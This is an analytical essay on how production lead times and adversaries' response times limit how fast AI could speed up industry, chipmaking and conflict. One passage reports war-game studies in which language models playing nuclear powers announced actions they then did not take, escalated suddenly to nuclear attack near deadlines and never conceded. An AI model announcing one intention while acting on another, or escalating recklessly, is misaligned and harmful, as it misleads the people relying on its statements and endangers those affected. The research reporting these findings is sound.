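Test wafers use machine time that the fab could spend on chips to sell. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) modelled this trade-off in *Learning and process improvement during production ramp-up*. A new product usually sells for its highest price when it first comes out, so early experiments cost the most in lost sales. They are also the most valuable, because engineers can apply what they learn to every later unit.

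Suppose a fab can process 1,000 wafers a week and has a yield of 40%. Without experiments, it produces the equivalent of 20,800 perfect wafers in a year. If it uses a fifth of its capacity for experiments during the first six months, and these raise the yield to 70% for the rest of the year, it produces about 26,500. If it runs the same experiments in the second half of the year instead, it produces only about 18,700, because the yield doesn't rise until the year is over.

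Terwiesch and Bohn also considered how fast to run a new process. Running it faster makes more units but also more defects, so a manager who pushes for volume too early can end up with fewer good units. Fast AI would speed up the analysis, but the factory would still have to give up some production to get the data.

### Learning by output and learning by time

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general, such a *learning curve* has the form

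cost of unit n = cost of first unit × n^(−b)

For a 20% fall per doubling, b is about 0.32, and the hundredth aircraft takes 23% as much labour as the first.

The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship of which American yards built about 2,700 between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery, and the average later fell to about 42. As a publicity stunt, one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had assembled large sections beforehand.

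Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found in the records that shipyards invested heavily in equipment while they were building the Liberty ships. This investment accounted for roughly half of the productivity gain that earlier studies had credited to learning. A few per cent more came from lower quality, which showed up as cracks in the ships' hulls. Economists had long treated the ships as a nearly pure case of workers learning from practice. The yards did learn a great deal, but anyone who credits the whole gain to practice will overestimate how much costs fall when output rises.

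It is also hard to tell whether learning depends on how much a factory has made or on how long it has been running. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling of total output also falls by a steady percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared formulas based on output with formulas based on time for 62 technologies, and found that output predicted costs only slightly better.

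A learning curve based on total output can underestimate costs if AI and robots suddenly expand production. Suppose a yard builds one ship a month for 64 months, and the curve predicts that the last ship costs 26% as much as the first. If 64 yards each build one ship in the same month instead, the curve still predicts 26% because total output is the same. But no crew has learned anything from a finished ship, so the real cost would be close to that of a first ship.

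The 64 yards could learn a lot by the second month if each tried a different method and all then adopted the best. People aren't very good at sharing lessons this way. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that Liberty ship yards that opened later started out more productive, but once a yard was in production, it seemed to gain nothing from what other yards learned. Copies of an AI could share a lesson the day one of them learned it.

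### A data centre in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI says it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. When Epoch AI estimates how long large American data centres take to build, it assumes by default that 150 days pass between finishing the roof and starting operation, which is longer than the whole Colossus build.

xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory, so it didn't need to put up a building. The local grid couldn't yet supply enough electricity, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county treated these as temporary, which let xAI start running them without the usual air-pollution permit. It also bought the chips, servers and cooling equipment from companies that already made them. Colossus shows how quickly a determined company can put existing products together, but the 122 days don't include the months that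 each chip spent in a fab or the years it took to build the fab.

This kind of shortcut gets harder to take as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers at first only had to rent a few chips, but later had to negotiate for tens of thousands and wait for delivery. To grow further, they need new data centres and fabs, which take years to build.

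### Factories that build factories

If robots could do all the work of making robots, including building the factories and mining the materials, their number could grow much faster than it does today. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the first doubling after full automation might take about a year, with today's machines and plenty of AI to direct them.

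Forethought gets this figure in two ways. One is to divide the value of a factory's equipment by the value it produces in a year. American manufacturing in 2022 had $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and produced $2.6 trillion, which gives about two years. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio but must be a slip, since manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy that was then worth some $26 trillion.) Forethought then assumes that better management by AI would make production two to four times as fast.

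The other way is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

The five-month estimate leaves out the time it takes to build a factory, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double every year, the owner has to recover the cost in one year, which raises that part of the price tenfold. New factories also take one or two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to a year or less because AI would replace expensive engineers and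 managers.

They also argue that people can build very ambitious factories in under a year when they try hard, and that robot makers could take over existing factories at first. These points are reasonable for car plants but less so for fabs, which take more than a year and a half to build on average even in the fastest countries. They end their appendix by saying that early doublings would probably take "a few years", which is slower than the one year in the main text.

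### Counting what every industry needs

Binder covers the whole supply chain. He starts from US government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds how much equipment each one uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. In a simple version, an economy has $100 of equipment and produces $110 of goods a year. If it uses up $40 of those goods as materials and $10 replacing worn-out machines, it has $60 left for new equipment, so it can grow by 60% a year. With hundreds of industries, Binder uses a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix in which all of them can grow together at the highest possible rate.

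The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more obstacles.

| Included in the estimate | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
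| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Delays add surprisingly little to the doubling time. The cost figures already include some of the effect of waiting, because investors pay interest while a factory is being built. At 5% interest, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the cost. That greatly understates the effect of waiting in an economy growing at 80% a year, so Binder accounts for the rest separately. He assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout construction. If every building took two years, his tables would still give a doubling time of around 15 months, not counting the higher cost of mining and energy.

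But these figures describe an economy already reorganised for growth, with far more construction and machine-building than today's. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that today's economy would need several years to double its total production after full automation. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Those first few years matter more than the later growth rate to someone worried about a sudden lead.

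Binder's later estimate for the reorganised economy is even shorter, at four to eight months. He assumes that cheap robot labour makes some older production methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, so it could pay back its cost sooner. He also assumes cheaper machines that wear out faster, and admits that much of this is uncertain.

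### When delay becomes the limit

Faster growth makes each month of delay more costly. In Binder's simplest model,

g = A × e^(−gτ)

Here g is the economy's growth rate, A is the dollar value of new equipment that each dollar of equipment makes per year, and τ is the delay in years before new equipment starts working. The last term is there because equipment that starts working today came from the smaller economy of τ years ago.

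| Delay | Doubling time if A = 0.8 | Doubling time if A = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow ten times as fast if new factories open immediately, but only about 3.3 times as fast if they take a year to open. The economy can double in less time than it takes to open a factory because many factories are under construction at once, but the first new one still takes a full year.

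This weakens Forethought's case for very fast growth later on. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when the cost of robots halves, their growth rate doubles. Drawing on learning curves from other industries, they expect the cost to halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If each halving took three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the doubling time would fall to a week in just under five years, with about 140,000 times as many robots by then. But with a fixed delay of six months, going from A = 8 to A = 16 speeds up growth by only a third. To reach doubling times of weeks, robots would have to build and start up factories in weeks too.

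Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations could at best double in days or weeks, because some animal populations grow at similar speeds. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in about a day under ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks.

The comparison with flies shows that physics allows a complicated machine to copy itself in days. But a fly eats food made by other living things, while a robot economy would have to produce its own steel, chips and electricity. On the other hand, machines might be able to copy themselves faster than flies do, since evolution wasn't selecting only for speed. The other calculation extends learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It tells us little, because the doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second depending on the curve used.

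### Past surges and scarce parts

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider the period before robots can build robots, when people still run the factories. They looked at how quickly production grew when demand suddenly rose. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, or a doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber grew even faster, but the United States still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

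They then looked at what might limit robot production. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, where it may be quicker to convert a car plant, which takes six to ten months. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision *reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak motion into the slow, strong motion a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million a year of one type, and a humanoid robot needs six of them, so there are enough for only 500,000 robots a year, though that is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

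If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Building factories would take up most of the first year. Their estimate is compatible with Binder's, because he assumes that machines already do all the work and that the economy makes every part in the right proportion. Actual growth has to start with the parts and factories that exist, and a shortage of one kind of gear can delay everything else.

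Chips might be the next such shortage. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chip production has such long lead times that extra spending might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip capacity. That works if planners start early enough, but it doesn't help in the first few years, when demand for chips is high and the new fabs aren't finished.

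### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how long each takes to produce better AI.

| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months |
| Chip design | Adapting fabs and making enough of the new chips | Many months |
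| Chip production | Building new fabs | Years |

Software could improve faster than that, since training runs may get shorter and some improvements don't need a full run. A fab can start making a new chip design within weeks, but one batch of better chips adds little to the world's total computing power. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate it would take about 12 months to make as many new chips as already exist. This estimate is rough because revenue also depends on prices. Developers could get enough chips for their largest training runs sooner by giving those runs a bigger share of the chips they have.

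An average fab takes 682 days to build, long enough for a company to train seven models one after another at three months each. If software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, most of the change could happen before the first new fab opens. Otherwise, progress will depend on chip design and then on construction. Davidson and colleagues expect a boom driven by software alone to concentrate power in whoever owns the best algorithms and the existing chips. A boom that needs new fabs would give more power to countries that can build them and would be much harder to hide, because rivals can see a fab going up long before it makes its first chip.

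## Waiting for an adversary to respond

A government that sees a rival building a fab might build its own, restrict exports of chipmaking machines, or do nothing for a year. The rival may need to know which before choosing its next step. A million copies of an AI could list the possible responses in an afternoon, but they couldn't make the government choose one.

An adversary chooses how long to take to respond, whereas cells take three weeks to grow no matter who is waiting. It may delay because the delay hurts the other side or because an election is coming. It may also respond deceptively, for example by protesting loudly about something that doesn't worry it. Silence is hard to interpret too, since it could mean that the adversary hasn't noticed, doesn't care, or is preparing something in secret.

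A government can't repeat a threat under the same conditions, the way a biologist can repeat a confusing experiment with another vial of the same cells. Suppose it threatens a small tariff, the rival ignores the threat, and the government backs down. The government still doesn't know how the rival would have reacted to a large tariff, and the rival now has a reason to treat the next threat as a bluff. Because each test changes the rival, the government learns less from ten tests than a biologist would from ten experiments on identical cells.

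### Boyd's cycle

The best-known account of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting, usually called the *OODA loop*. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* dates his phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s or earlier. Boyd never published his theory in full, and the main source is a set of lecture slides, according to INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010).

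The sketch of the loop in Boyd's *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (1995) includes feedback from an "unfolding interaction with environment", which doesn't run at the speed of the person thinking. In the popular version, by contrast, whoever goes round the loop faster wins. Richard Murray, an engineering professor, made a similar argument at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), saying that developing software faster lets forces respond inside an adversary's loop.

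Suppose two governments are negotiating, and the first needs two days to prepare each offer. If it could think roughly 100 times faster, it would need only half an hour, but the second government would still take ten days to reply.

| Event | Two days per offer | Half an hour per offer |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Day 2 | Day 0 |
| First reply | Day 12 | Day 10 |
| Second offer | Day 14 | Day 10 |
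| Second reply | Day 24 | Day 20 |
| Third offer | Day 26 | Day 20 |
| Third reply | Day 36 | Day 30 |

The faster government saves six days out of 36, and getting even faster could save at most another hour or two. It could send its second offer without waiting for a reply to the first, but then it would be improving its offer without knowing whether the other side would have accepted the first one.

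Speed helps much more when a side can keep moving without waiting for its adversary to respond. Suppose an army needs three days to respond to each enemy advance and can handle only one at a time. The table compares an attacker who advances every three days with one who advances every day.

| Day | Advances, one every three days | Advances, one a day | Answered in either case | Unanswered, slow attacker | Unanswered, fast attacker |
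|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The fast attacker makes advances faster than the defender can answer them, so the defender's queue keeps growing, like that of an overloaded instrument. By day 12, the defender is answering advances more than a week old.

Something like this happened in France in 1940. German tanks crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. The French commander, Gamelin, ordered a counter-attack on 19 May, but the government replaced him that day and his successor cancelled the order. By the time the successor settled on a similar plan, the chance had largely gone. The Germans were limited too, because their tanks needed fuel and their infantry marched on foot. A side gains from deciding faster only if it can also act faster and its next move doesn't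 depend on the enemy's reply to its last one. It also gains only if the defender has no single response, such as a general retreat, that answers many moves at once.

### Moves and countermoves in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced several estimates of how long an adversary takes to adapt, although they measure different things. The most specific one is for Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in writing in March 2024 that it hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. He also said that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes both figures. The two-week figure covers weapons in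 general and is better treated as a rule of thumb.

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes innovation cycles of weeks rather than months or years. It draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers as well as Australian officials. Interviews are good evidence that people at the front find the pace very fast, but weaker evidence of how long a cycle takes. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes come three to six months after Ukrainian innovations. Its analysis includes changes to training and to how units move, which probably explains some of the difference, because an army can adjust a jammer much faster than it can retrain its soldiers.

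Each side also gets results quickly because it tries things so often. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* quotes an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that equals about one drone lost every four minutes. With so many encounters, a unit can find out within days whether a change to its drones has helped. At this level the opponent is thousands of separate crews, so trials are close to repeatable.

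But a countermeasure that works can make the next one harder to find. Drone makers switched to new radio frequencies when jamming got better, so the other side needed more jammers to cover them all. Then both armies began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam, so adjusting jammers faster doesn't help against them. The Lowy Institute says these have severely limited what electronic warfare can do against drones.

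Responding with new aircraft takes much longer than responding with new settings. Russia began launching propeller-driven Shahed attack drones in 2022. In April 2024, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, Ukraine opened a competition for cheap drones to intercept them, and its defences were eventually stopping about 90% of the Shaheds. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, drawing on Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters, reports that their launches rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August. When Ukraine tested new interceptors in early July, several became hard to control at high speed and others crashed.

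Ukraine's interception rate then partly recovered. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that the share of jet-powered drones intercepted rose from 50–60% in the summer to 77.4% a few months later. The higher figure comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success.

### Strips of foil

In the Second World War, British and German engineers both discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill a radar screen with false echoes. Each side held the idea back because it feared the other would copy it. Britain had the strips ready by the spring of 1942 but waited more than a year to use them, until a raid on Hamburg on 24 July 1943.

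| Night | Target | British bombers sent | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 1943 | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 23 August 1943 | Berlin | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |
| 30 March 1944 | Nuremberg | 795 | 95 | 11.9% |

These figures come from Royal Air Force records of how many aircraft it sent out and how many it lost. The counts are reliable, but the raids differed in distance and weather, so the foil explains only part of the change.

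The Germans had been using radar on the ground to guide each fighter to a bomber. Within weeks of Hamburg, they were sending many more fighters to hunt freely over the target, a method they had begun trying before the British used foil. Over the following winter they also fitted their fighters with a new radar that the existing foil strips didn't affect. The British learned how it worked only in July 1944, when a German crew landed in England by mistake, and they had suitable strips in use within weeks. Most of the delay in the British response came from not having one of the new radars to examine, and more thinking would not have provided one.

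### Predicting the response

Sometimes one side can learn the other's response by listening in. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the British used double agents and an imaginary army to suggest that the main attack would come near Calais. By 1 June, Allied codebreakers had read a telegram in which Japan's ambassador in Berlin reported that Hitler had recently told him he expected smaller landings elsewhere, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. This gave the planners evidence that the deception was working without waiting to see whether German troops moved. Listening in fails if the opponent suspects it, and it can't reveal a decision the opponent hasn't made yet.

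Planners who don't wait for an adversary to respond have to predict the response, perhaps with a plan ready for each possibility. Game theory shows that an adversary can limit how well this works by choosing at random. Suppose a general must send each convoy down one of two roads, and the enemy can watch only one. If the enemy always watches the road the last convoy used, a general who predicts this can get every convoy through. But an enemy who notices that he is being predicted has good reason to pick a road by coin toss. The general then can't get more than half of the convoys through on average, however good his model of the enemy is.

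War games let planners rehearse many responses in a few days, and language models can now play every side. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as Kennedy's advisers spoke in 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

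Actions were scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, forecasts were off by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Payne considers these forecasts generally accurate. The players' announcements were less reliable, matching their actions only about 70% of the time.

Some forecasts failed badly in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all four, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline, often by escalating suddenly near the end. In one of them, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's past restraint and predicted that it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which a rule simulating accidents then turned into all-out war. Gemini had plenty of evidence about its opponent, but all of it came from before the deadline was close. Payne notes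 that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

No model made even a small concession in any of the games. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take his missiles out of Cuba, so planners who had rehearsed only with these models would not have practised for what happened. Other tests found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models ran eight countries during a simulated 14-day crisis. Tension rose at first in every scenario, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the decisions to escalate. Payne also cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than human experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

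Newer models may play better, but checking them is a harder problem because there have been very few real nuclear crises to compare them with. A million games could show in detail how one model behaves, but not whether a particular leader would do the same.

### Many probes, or one plan for every response

Asking many parties at once lets the waits for their answers overlap. A government that wants to know who would join a trade agreement can approach 30 other countries in the same week instead of one after another. This works well if the countries decide separately and their answers matter about equally. If the agreement depends on one large country, the government learns little from the other 29 replies about what that country will do.

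Secrecy also gets harder to keep as the number of probes rises. If each of 100 private approaches has a 1% chance of leaking, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The main rival then learns of the plan and can start responding early. Parallel probes are therefore most useful against many independent parties and least useful against a single opponent whose parts report to the same headquarters.

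A plan that works whatever the opponent does avoids the wait. For example, the operator of a fibre-optic drone doesn't need to know which frequencies the enemy will jam. Such plans usually have drawbacks, and the drone's cable adds weight and limits its range. Suppose a specialised plan is worth 10 if the opponent responds as expected and nothing otherwise, while a general one is worth 6 either way. The specialised plan is better only if its makers are more than 60% sure of the response. The general plan can still fail if the opponent does something nobody considered, such as shooting the drone down instead of jamming it.

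Surprise can also remove the need to wait for an adversary's response, at least until the plan is over. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into the country. Molloy reports that the operation took one year, six months and nine days from start to finish. As long as Russia noticed nothing, Ukraine did not have to wait for a Russian response between stages. Once an opponent has seen such a plan, it is likely to defend against a second attempt.

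### When both sides are automated

If both sides use fast AI, neither may have to wait long for the other to respond. Financial markets already work like this. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can respond in a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts, soon began selling them, and then traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the traders kept exchanging the same contracts until volume reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500.

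According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee agreed the pause had worked that day, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

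Regulators reconstructed much of this detail from trading records. They published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after 147, according to the list of reports in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The five-second pause could take effect in time because people had chosen the rule for it beforehand.

Armed conflict would not speed up as much, because ships and aircraft still have to move. Suppose each exchange in a crisis takes six days. Moving forces takes two, and each side spends one day on staff analysis and one on its leaders' decision. If software does the analysis 100 times faster for both sides, an exchange takes just over four days, and the leaders' decisions take up two of them. If one side also hands its decisions to software, an exchange takes about three days, or about two if both sides do.

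Each side would be tempted to hand decisions to AI before the other did, since the faster side can make several moves before the slower one responds. But a slow decision gives people time to find out that an action was a mistake. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without approval from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed four days earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing a missile site. Kennedy decided to wait, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day.
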